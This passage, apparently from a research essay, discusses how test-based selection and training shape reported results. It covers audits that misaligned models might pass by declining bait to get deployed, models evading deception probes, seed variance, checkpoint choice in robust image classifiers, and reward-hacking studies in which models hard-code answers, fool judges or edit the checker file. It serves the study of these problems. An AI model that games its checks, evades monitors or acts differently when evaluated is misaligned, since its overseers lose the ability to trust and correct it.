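
In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider which misaligned models would survive such audits. Developers can catch a model that pursues reward above all else by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that needs to be deployed to achieve a long-term goal has a reason to turn the offer down. Repeated auditing could therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave the models that are best at getting deployed. Mallen and Shlegeris add that developers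 who keep finding problems may end up training on something very close to their own tests. Such training can also make a model better at noticing when it is being evaluated, which they think happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For similar reasons, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) proposes predicting misalignment from the training data before training begins, so that developers need fewer rounds of repair.

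Repeatedly optimizing against the same tests can improve models' behavior beyond those tests. In a 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe AI systems that designed training methods and data to improve scores on several public safety benchmarks at once, covering ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the systems had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the new benchmark and the audits may miss some of the same failures as the original benchmarks.

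### When training on the test is better

Critics of the thought experiment also question its starting point. Ordinary training already rewards behavior that helps a model pass misalignment tests, such as giving answers that look honest to a judge, and the training text may describe the tests. Training has therefore already influenced how models do on a test before any filtering takes place. A developer has to measure the test's error rate on models from the training recipe in use, because an error rate measured on another recipe's models may be badly wrong.

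The formula for the odds holds for any training method, and training on the test can change both ratios in it. Such training usually makes the test less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models. In the example, filtering gives a 50% chance of alignment. If training on the test made it useless as a test but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer should train on it. This might happen if the penalty acts early, while the model is still too weak to fool the test, and if the good behavior it learns persists as it becomes more capable.

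Cost is another reason, because a developer who can afford only three full training runs has a 55% chance of getting no model that passes. The developer may then have to choose between training on the test and releasing a model that failed it.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) points out that all training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers already do this with a model's outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to rule out doing it with the model's internals. One method uses a probe, a small classifier that checks the model's internal state for signs of deception, for example. Training tends to find the easiest way to satisfy a probe, so a probe that can be fooled can still work if fooling it is harder than learning the desired behavior.

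Nanda worries less about training a model against a fixed probe than against one that developers retrain every hundred steps or so. If the probe is fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards that works. Constantly retraining the probe makes it more likely that the model ends up in a state that no probe can read.

Commenters on the post replied that developers need at least one detector that they have never trained on. Without it, they can't tell whether the model has stopped misbehaving or its misbehavior has only become harder to detect. This is a good reason to keep some detectors out of training, but not necessarily all of them.

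### Where dropping runs fits in

The methods discussed so far differ in how often a test's results influence the model, and in how directly they do so.

| Procedure | What the test result changes | Results per run |
|---|---|---|
| Check one finished model | Whether the developer releases it | One |
| Retrain until a model passes | Which run the developer keeps | One |
| Keep the highest-scoring run | Which run the developer keeps, with a preference for extreme scores | One |
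| Audit, rewind and retrain | The recipe for the next run | Several, often with explanations |
| Drop flagged answers during training | Which answers the model learns from | One per answer |
| Penalize flagged answers during training | The reward for each answer | One per answer |

In Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a typical run had 400 steps with 256 answers each, so a detector could influence training 102,400 times. Stronger signals from the detector suppressed reward hacking better but made evasion more likely. Dropping the answers that a probe flagged, without penalizing them, kept the model from changing its internal state to evade the probe, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

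Dropping whole runs can be much less like training on the test. Suppose a team defines a hacked run in advance, checks each finished run once, never changes the recipe in response, and picks at random from the runs that pass. This is essentially the procedure in the thought experiment, and the reported run is less likely to be a hack than one picked without the check. But informal filtering has no written rules, so a team can drift toward training on its check without noticing.

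Repeated checks are one way that filtering on a test can become like training on it. Someone who watches a run every day can stop it just before the cheating becomes obvious and keep the last checkpoint that looked clean. The run has then had many chances to pass, even though the decision feels like a single exclusion.

Feedback matters even more, and its effect depends on what the researchers change. If they read a hacked answer and repair the flaw in the scoring program, that trick no longer earns a reward, even where their check would have missed it. If they instead adjust the learning rate or the mix of tasks until the check stops finding hacks, the new settings may produce a model that hacks less or one whose hacks the check misses, and the check gives the same result either way.

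Teams also tend to use the same detector for a long time. If a team has adjusted a recipe over three projects using one detector, the recipe reflects far more of that detector's results than those from the few runs in the latest paper. Readers can't see this history, and the researchers may not remember all of it.

A team can estimate how much less reliable its check has become by keeping a second, different check unused until the end. If the first check is still as reliable as it was originally, the second should find about as many hacks among the surviving runs as the first check's original error rate predicts. If it finds clearly more, that would suggest the team has been selecting runs whose hacks the first check misses.

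## How much scores move between seeds and checkpoints

The calculations so far mostly assumed that runs of one recipe differ by about 2 points, but measured spreads vary widely. In some experiments repeated runs agree to within a point, while in others the same update teaches a model a skill in one run and fails completely in the next. The spread determines how much a researcher can gain by picking a run, and how many runs it takes to tell whether a method is better or just lucky.

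### Picking the best of 100 seeds

Roth ran the largest experiment on seed-picking, training small classifiers for tabular data with up to 100 seeds on each of 1,965 datasets and comparing the best seed's AUC with the average. AUC is the share of pairs, one positive and one negative example, that a classifier ranks in the right order. For random forests, which combine many randomly varied decision trees, the best of 10 seeds scored 0.016 above the average and the best of 100 scored 0.026 above it. Reporting the best of 100 therefore makes a random forest seem to rank 2.6 more pairs in every hundred correctly than it does on average. Logistic regression showed no gain, because it reaches the same model from any seed.

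The normal-distribution formula for the best of n runs fits Roth's results well. With a standard deviation of 0.0104 between seeds, it predicts gains of 0.012, 0.016, 0.020, 0.023 and 0.026 for the best of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 seeds. Roth measured the same gains, except for 0.021 at 25 seeds and 0.024 at 50. But another experiment in the same paper found a gain of 0.045 for the best of 10, so the size of the gain depends a good deal on how the comparison is set up.

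Roth attributes the gain from picking the best of ten seeds entirely to measurement noise, because the gain nearly disappears with larger samples. It dropped most between 2,000 rows, where it was 0.059, and 5,000 rows, where it was 0.007. That drop looks too steep for noise alone, because noise from a finite test falls with the square root of the test's size, which would bring 0.059 down only to about 0.037. The larger samples came only from the 152 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, so the change of datasets probably explains some of the drop.

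This reassuring result probably doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Roth assumes that all seeds produce equally good models, and did not test neural networks. The assumption is plausible for a random forest, where chance differences between trees mostly average out. In reinforcement learning, though, updates reinforce any useful approach that a run happens to find early, and another run may never find it. Small chance differences can therefore grow until the runs produce truly different models. A larger test will measure that difference more precisely but won't reduce it.

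### Repeated runs of language models

Reinforcement-learning researchers knew about this problem before they worked on language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that results were sensitive to seeds and implementation details. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) proposed more reliable ways to summarize a few runs, including the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examined reproducibility in reasoning language models.

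In some recent experiments, scores varied little between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was under 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, and the three settings ranked in the same order on every seed. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two seeds of one recipe differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where they differed by 4.0.

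*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar agreement between three runs of an 8-billion-parameter model from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, which trains models to carry out tasks on a computer. Average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the main benchmarks and from 26.5% to 28.5% on benchmarks not used during development. The runs differed in the step at which the team saved the model, and one used a different learning rate. If anything, these differences should widen the spread compared with exact repeats.

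Scores on single benchmarks varied more than the averages. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the three models scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%. The comparison leaves out the end of training. In the main run, the reward rose from 0.47 to a peak of 0.51 near step 35, then collapsed to 0.14. Raoof and colleagues take the three models as evidence that training is stable before the collapse, but they don't show how much complete runs would differ.

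Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found far less agreement between runs. They tried to correct individual mistakes made by a model that operates websites. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the model never clicked the filter for remote jobs because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. Their update combined a reward for progress with examples of the right action, both from a stronger model. They ran the update five times and tested each resulting model on 21 screenshots where the stronger model called for a correction. The models made that correction at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, compared with 0.05 before the update. In an earlier draft, they reported 0 successes in 14 tries and concluded that training could not teach this click.

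To find the cause of the variation, Sahu and Pandey trained models on three batches of data with eight seeds each. The seed explained only about 10% of the variance on this task, while the batch of data explained 48%. When they retrained one identical configuration with the same seed, the success rate went from 0.05 to 0.86.

Raoof and colleagues averaged over hundreds of tasks that draw on many skills, whereas Sahu and Pandey measured one action, which probably explains most of the contrast between their results. If a benchmark averages scores on 100 skills, and each score varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 35 points, the average has a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. A steady average can therefore hide large changes in individual behaviors such as reward hacking.

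The models also differed in how well they could do the tasks before training. Raoof and colleagues' model could already do many of them, and reinforcement learning added about 5 points on the main benchmarks. Sahu and Pandey's model produced the right click in 1.4% of samples before training, so the update had to build the skill from almost nothing. Their second model, Fara-7B, which they describe as click-heavy, learned the same click without any run collapsing. The amount of data may also matter. Raoof and colleagues used 512 attempts per update, while some of Sahu and Pandey's runs had as few as 7 examples. With so few examples, an unlucky batch can do much more harm.

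Average scores can still vary between seeds, because one change in a model's behavior can affect many answers at once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek from worked examples, without reinforcement learning. Three seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. In the weakest run, 41% of answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than every effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The three models were more consistent on other measures. They all reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

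### What picking does to five real runs

Sahu and Pandey's five results make it possible to work out how different selection rules would have changed the reported success rate.

| Selection rule | Reported rate, on average |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five runs | 0.53 |
| Better of two runs | 0.76 |
| Best of three runs | 0.84 |
| Best of all five runs | 0.86 |
| Mean after dropping the run at 0.00 | 0.67 |
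| Mean after dropping the runs at 0.00 and 0.24 | 0.81 |

Training twice and reporting the better run adds 23 points. Dropping the two weak runs as "broken" adds 28, even though the researcher then averages all the remaining runs.

The mean of all five runs, 0.53, is not a good description either, since no run scored close to it. In a set of ten runs, Sahu and Pandey found two clusters, around 0.09 and 0.80. The evidence for two separate peaks is suggestive (p = 0.07), and with only five runs the same test gave p = 0.38. They report an interquartile mean of 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.81. The interquartile mean limits the effect of outliers, but on this topic the outliers may be the main result. With ten runs it leaves out the worst two completely, so a recipe that fails badly a fifth of the time could still score well. Listing all ten scores would show those failures.

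### Four kinds of noise

An error bar is only useful if it measures the right kind of variation. Four kinds affect a reported score.

| Kind of noise | What a researcher has to repeat | What the error bar supports |
|---|---|---|
| Between seeds | The whole training run | A claim about what the recipe usually produces |
| Between checkpoints | The test, at several steps of one run | A claim about how much the stopping point matters |
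| Between repeated evaluations | The test, on the same checkpoint and questions | A claim about how reproducible one model's score is |
| From a finite test | Nothing, as a formula gives it | A claim about one model's score on similar questions |

The last kind is the easiest to calculate, and papers often report it alone. For N independent questions and a true accuracy of p, the 95% margin is about

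±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 16.3 points for 36 questions, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a project that chose among checkpoints of a search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint at step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions. With 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. The optimizer's curse predicts such a fall, because choosing the checkpoint with the best score favors those that scored high by chance.

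A bigger test can't replace more runs. Suppose that true accuracy across runs of a recipe has a standard deviation of 5 points, and a researcher tests one run on 500 questions. The test adds an error of 2.2 points, for a total of 5.5. With 5,000 questions, the test error shrinks to 0.7 points, but the total is still 5.0.

Repeating an evaluation can also give different scores, because a language model samples its words at random and computer tasks don't always unfold the same way. When Raoof and colleagues tested one checkpoint twice, most benchmark scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and the score on a 50-task benchmark differed by about 11. Sahu and Pandey got the same result when they re-evaluated a model, but their training runs varied enormously, so a repeatable evaluation doesn't show that the training method is reliable.

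Changes in the evaluation procedure can shift scores more than random sampling does. Verma reports two evaluations of another checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, that gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The choice of questions can't explain a difference this large, and Verma leaves it unresolved. Both evaluations ranked the same checkpoint first.

How much scores vary between checkpoints depends heavily on the stage of training. *Where and What to Reward?* compared recipes after one pass through the data, when scores on the coding test HumanEval ranged from 7.3 to 73.2. The paper attributes these differences mostly to how quickly each model learned the answer format, so a comparison of early checkpoints would have shown a huge effect that had little to do with coding ability. By the fifth pass, most of the recipes had similar coding scores. Training is much more stable on Roth's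 tabular datasets, where using the test set to decide when to stop raised the average AUC by only 0.008, though it raised AUC on 76% of datasets.

Error bars from within one run can be badly misleading about a method. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with one of two rewards, then measured how much their behavior depended on their written reasoning. Three seeds with the first reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher with one seed could have published a significant effect in either direction. The second reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The spread between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards.

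Researchers also mean different things by a new seed. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* reports a spread over three seeds, but all its reinforcement-learning runs start from the same model, produced by one round of supervised training, so the spread excludes random variation from that earlier stage. Sahu and Pandey found that keeping part of the training process the same across runs can hide most of the instability. When they drew each run's training data from one common batch, the standard deviation on the hardest task was 0.18, and none of 24 runs scored below 0.10. With independently collected batches, the standard deviation was 0.36, and three of ten runs scored below 0.10.

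### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains n runs with each of two methods and compares the averages. If runs of each method have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For the usual 5% significance test, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 times this large. For a real gain of Δ to pass in 80% of experiments, Δ itself must be larger by another 0.84 standard deviations:

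Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

Verma uses this formula with the 5-point spread measured in that project's runs. To detect a gain of 2 points, n is 2 × 7.85 × 25 / 4, or 98.1, which rounds up to 99 runs per method and 198 in total. Detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many runs.

| Spread between runs | Gain of 5 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
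|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 | 63 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 | 393 |
| 10 points | 63 | 175 | 393 | 1,570 |

The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known, and a few runs give only a very imprecise estimate of it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take 21 runs per method if the true value were 2.3, and about 3,000 if it were 27.7.

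Few teams can afford even 99 runs of a large model, and many compare one run of each method. With a spread of 5 points between runs, a method that is truly 2 points better will look worse in 39% of such comparisons. Sahu and Pandey did a similar calculation using a 7.7-point gain that another paper had reported for its method and the spread of about 30 points on their own clicking tasks. They found that the better method would score lower in 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons. That figure applies only if scores in the other experiment varied as much as theirs, which they couldn't check.

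Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. Sahu and Pandey estimate that five or fewer runs are enough to show that their update beats the original model, but that distinguishing two tasks whose success rates differ by 18 points would take about 46 runs per task. In the low-variance experiments on code, three seeds were enough to rank the settings.

Reducing the spread between seeds can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that storing model weights with 4-bit numbers cut the standard deviation between seeds to about a third, which reduced the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. Matching the data may also help. If two methods train on the same batches and each batch helps or harms both equally, its effect cancels out when their scores are subtracted. On Sahu and Pandey's hardest task, that would remove 48% of the variance and nearly halve the number of runs needed.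 The reduction is smaller if the methods respond differently to the same data.

Even a hundred seeds measure variation only in the setting where they were run. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) re-tested 11 published techniques for training models while protecting the privacy of the training data, and got results consistent with all 11 papers. When they changed the dataset or the type of model, only seven techniques produced the full improvements claimed. Some of the remaining papers had reported a single run, and others had tested a narrow set of tasks, which more seeds would not have fixed.

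## Image classifiers whose reported robustness depended on the checkpoint

In the late 2010s, researchers published several methods for making image classifiers harder to fool. Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later re-ran the basic method that these were meant to improve on. They kept a checkpoint from before the end of training and matched nearly all of the newer results.

### Training against an attack

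A classifier that recognizes a photograph of a cat may call it a frog after someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Adversarial training prepares the classifier for this by attacking it during training. For each training image x_i with label y_i, an attack looks for the small change δ that most increases the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is. The update then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

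min over θ of Σ_i [ max over δ of loss(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i) ]

Usually, δ can change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random δ and takes ten or twenty small steps that raise the loss, trimming δ whenever a step takes it past the limit. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the classifier gets right under attack, and robust error is 100% minus that figure.

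*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a method that trains classifiers on unaltered images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the classifier's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they reported a robust error of 43.4%, which was 9.6 points lower than the 53.0% for an earlier model from plain adversarial training.

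### The same method, stopped earlier

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, ran plain adversarial training for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end. They named this rise robust overfitting. When they ran the released TRADES code for 200 epochs, robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end.

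The TRADES paper gives a training length of 100 epochs, but its code stops after 76, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. In the reproduction by Rice and colleagues, the checkpoint after epoch 76 was the best of all 100, so anyone who followed only the paper would have trained past it.

With the network and attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, the best checkpoint of plain training had an error of 42.3%, slightly below the published 43.4% for TRADES. A somewhat stronger version of the attack raised the errors of the two reproduced models to 43.2% and 45.0%. Those figures and the two final errors allow four comparisons:

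| Checkpoints compared | Plain training | TRADES | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the end | 51.4% | 50.6% | 0.8 points |
| Both at their best | 43.2% | 45.0% | −1.8 |
| Plain at the end, TRADES at its best | 51.4% | 45.0% | 6.4 |
| Plain at its best, TRADES at the end | 43.2% | 50.6% | −7.4 |

The two methods are close whenever they follow the same rule. A mismatch in stopping time can produce a large lead for either one.

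Other measurements did not show the decline. While robust error on test images rose by 8 points, error on unaltered images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, and robust error on training images kept falling. In a similar experiment with a smaller network, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) found that after 200 epochs the classifier withstood attacks on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. A team that chose its checkpoint by accuracy on unaltered images or by robustness on training images would have kept a late checkpoint that was less robust on test images.

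The decline is common. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, robust error rose from a low of 71.9% to 78.6%. Rice and colleagues also continued training a publicly released ImageNet model, and its error rose from a low of 62.7% to an average of 85.5%. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the decline to excessive memorization of the training labels, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that it is milder when the attack can make only very small changes.

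### Choosing on the test set

"Best" in these comparisons means best on the test set, which researchers are not supposed to use for choosing checkpoints. To see how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those. With a smaller network, that checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. This 0.2-point difference is much smaller than the gap between the best and last checkpoints, which *Adversarial Weight Perturbation* measured at more than 8 points for the same type of network.

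The optimizer's curse is weak here because the real differences between checkpoints are much larger than the measurement noise. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a robust error near 47% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Checkpoints from the same run also tend to fail on the same images, which further reduces chance differences between them. The comparison comes from a single run, but the validation and test curves matched closely throughout it.

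Testing on fresh images protects only against luck, and a classifier can also score well because of a weakness in the attack. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained with the MART method that had 71.1% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack and 60.6% against a stronger set of attacks. The weaker attack missed small changes to the images that fooled the classifier. Using the same attack on a validation set would have produced a similarly inflated score. In this extreme case, the weakness in the attack inflated the score by more than 10 points, about fifty times the effect of choosing the checkpoint on the test set.

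### How much of the TRADES gain was real

Besides stopping time, weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero, was another hidden difference between methods. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings of 21 methods and found that only TRADES and the plain training of Rice and colleagues stopped early. TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain training. This difference probably helps explain why even the final checkpoint from Rice and colleagues, with 51.4% error, beat the older model, with 53.0%.

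Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Robust accuracy was as follows:

| Weight decay | Plain training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES leads by about 2 points in each row. But if each method keeps its original setting, plain training leads by more than a point, which may be why Rice and colleagues found TRADES slightly behind.

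Gowal and colleagues also found a small advantage for TRADES, using an explicit selection rule. They trained two models per setting, kept the checkpoint of each that did best on 1,024 validation images, and took the better model. TRADES reached 51.9%, while ten runs of plain training averaged 50.8% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Taking the better of two such runs adds at most about 0.13 points on average, so luck is unlikely to explain the 1.1-point lead. TRADES does seem to help, but by one or two points rather than nearly ten.

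### Rules that reorder the methods

Choosing a model is harder when the test images come from a source the developer has never seen. In domain generalization, for example, researchers might train a classifier on photographs and paintings and test it on sketches. They have no sketches for validation, so they must choose the model by some other rule. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) observes that some papers did not say how their models were chosen, so those models may have been chosen using the test data.

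"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared nine methods on seven datasets, training 45,900 networks and using three rules to select models. The first rule picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training sources. The second leaves out one training source at a time and picks the settings that do best on the omitted sources. The third uses images from the test source. The paper calls this rule an oracle and does not consider it a valid benchmark. The oracle was limited to 20 evaluations per method and could choose among finished runs, but not among checkpoints within a run.

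Invariant risk minimization (IRM) shows how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint can matter. IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every data source. Its rank is based on average accuracy across all seven datasets. One of them, Colored MNIST, contains handwritten digits whose color is a misleading clue to the label.

| Selection rule | IRM average | Plain training average | IRM rank among nine | IRM on Colored MNIST | Plain training on Colored MNIST |
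|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from training sources | 66.0% | 67.0% | 8th | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Leave one source out | 62.9% | 63.8% | 6th | 36.3% | 34.2% |
| Oracle | 69.2% | 68.9% | 2nd | 70.2% | 58.5% |

Most of IRM's rise comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, its oracle average is about 69%, the lowest of the nine methods. The changes in rank also exaggerate small differences, since no method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any rule. The Colored MNIST result is much stronger evidence, because IRM leads there by 11.7 points, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. That lead vanishes when the researcher chooses the model by accuracy on the training sources. IRM can produce a model that ignores the misleading color, but a researcher can't identify that model by its accuracy on images where color still helps.

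Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and that researchers should label any result chosen on test data as such. At least some later work followed their protocol, including *PGrad* (2023), which reports holding out 20% of each training source and choosing models by their accuracy on those images.

### Reporting the best and the last checkpoint

Some robustness researchers began to report results for both the best checkpoint and the last. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation* is an early example. Its method shifts the network's parameters in a harmful direction at each training step and trains the network to withstand this shift as well as adversarial inputs. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7% at the last checkpoint, but only from 52.8% to 55.4% at the best. Reporting only the last checkpoint would have made the method look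 about four times as effective, because most of the gain there came from preventing the drop in robust accuracy late in training, which early stopping also does.

In its main comparison, however, the same paper reports results from the best checkpoint for each attack. The figures in one row can therefore come from different checkpoints, and perhaps no single checkpoint achieves them all. An attacker would face only one model and could pick the attack that works best against it.

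*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) still reports accuracy under AutoAttack for both checkpoints and finds no drop between them with its method. Not all papers report both. Pang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD, and Gowal and colleagues report the one chosen on validation images.

Reporting robustness for both the best and final checkpoints shows whether a method raised the peak or slowed the decline after it, but it also encouraged researchers to minimize the gap between the two. A method can close that gap without improving the best checkpoint, or even by making it worse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) criticizes much of the work on robust overfitting for offering heuristics to reduce it instead of improving adversarial training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026)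 calls robust overfitting a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging (averaging the parameters over many steps) only partly relieve.

Robustness also improved for reasons other than stopping time. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained with TRADES and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack by using a larger network and 50 million artificial images. The model of Rice and colleagues reached 53.4%. Wang, Pang and colleagues also found that the artificial images eliminated robust overfitting.

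### What carries over to language models

A comparison between two training methods for language models also means little if one team stopped at the peak and the other trained to the end. If developers report both the best and final checkpoints for each method, in a paper or on a disclosure form, readers can easily see the mismatch. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set inflated the image classifiers' scores only slightly, but this is less likely to hold for language models because their benchmarks often have a few dozen or a few hundred questions, not 10,000.

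The best stopping time also transfers less easily between language-model runs than between image-classifier runs. Gowal and colleagues' ten classifiers differed by only about a quarter of a point, and on CIFAR-10 robustness usually peaked just after a planned cut in the learning rate. Some of the language-model recipes described earlier succeed with one seed and fail with another, so the best step in one run may be a poor choice in the next.

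Validation is much less useful for detecting reward hacking than for detecting robust overfitting. A classifier that has memorized its training images does worse on new ones, so a validation set reveals the problem. But a hack still earns its bonus on new problems if the same flawed program scores them. The MART model is a closer parallel to reward hacking because exposing its weakness took a stronger attack rather than new images.

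## Repeated runs of one recipe differ in whether and when they hack

The image classifiers lost robustness on a fairly regular schedule, but reward hacking in language models is much less regular. When researchers repeat a run with the same recipe, hacking may take over early, late or not at all.

### The onset of hacking

Deng and colleagues trained two versions of the Qwen3 language model, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They completed 325 runs of 33 recipes, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. Most runs contain the loophole described earlier, in which a model can write its own test function. In 20 runs, the scoring program instead accepts any solution that passes the examples printed in the problem, so a model can earn the full reward by hard-coding those examples' outputs.

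If H_t is the share of answers at step t that hack, the onset of hacking is the first step at which that share reaches one half:

t_50 = min{t : H_t ≥ 0.5}

If a run never gets that far, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset of hacking. The recorded onset therefore doesn't distinguish a run that never hacks from one that starts hacking at its last step.

Runs of one recipe start hacking at different times because the model draws its answers at random and each update depends on the draw. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a hack at first and each step samples 256 answers. The chance of drawing at least one hack in a step is about 2.5%, so the first hack appears after about 40 steps on average. But one run in ten will draw a hack within four steps, and one in ten will still have drawn none after 90.

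The effect of a hack also depends on which problem it turns up on. The update rule in these experiments divides each answer's weight by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so a lone success counts heavily. In a group of eight answers, a rewarded answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one and 0.54 if it is one of six, so a hack has more than four times the effect when every other answer failed. Each rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely, so small early differences between runs can grow quickly.

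### Why the starting rate is not enough

Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more often before training doesn't always reach onset sooner, because the rest of the recipe matters too. Sampling more answers per problem could bring onset forward, presumably because the model finds a rare hack sooner. Training on easy problems first also tended to bring it forward. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct answers are too rare to compete with a hack.

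Some hacks also spread more easily than others. In the runs with printed examples, faulty programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start, and blatant hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding still eventually took over.

The starting rate predicts more when combined with how often the hack works. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept an answer consisting only of an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". These tricks were too rare to take hold naturally, so the researchers used supervised training to plant them in the starting model. They then multiplied the rate at which the model produced each trick by the rate at which the judge accepted it.

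In the main experiment, at least one trick took hold in 12 runs, and the first to take hold was always the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first trick in only six of those runs. A trick took hold after the model had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples of it, and doubling the product roughly halved the time this took.

This doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues' finding. Lyu and colleagues kept the learning rate and the number of answers fixed, and counted an onset once a trick's share of answers had risen by five percentage points, long before it reached half. Difficulty still made a large difference. With planted tricks, 12 of 21 runs on hard problems hacked, compared with none of 12 on easy problems.

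Some seemingly random differences between seeds have a cause that researchers could measure before training. Lyu and colleagues planted a different mix of tricks for each seed. All three seeds hacked on hard problems with one judge, but only one of three did with another. That seed was the only one of the three whose highest product passed the level at which models adopted tricks elsewhere.

Seeds differ less when the starting model already hacks often. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the starting model hacked on 56% of test problems. Hacking increased in all five seeds, to an average of 98% of problems, while correct answers fell from 31% to 2%.

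At the other extreme, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle and write access to the file that checks the answer. Only two learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers then added an earlier step, training models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model and keeping only solutions that passed the check. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, and this filter kept them because it had the same flaw as the reward. Several models that had not learned to hack before now did so during reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating on 96% of the problems.

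### Five real runs against a simulator

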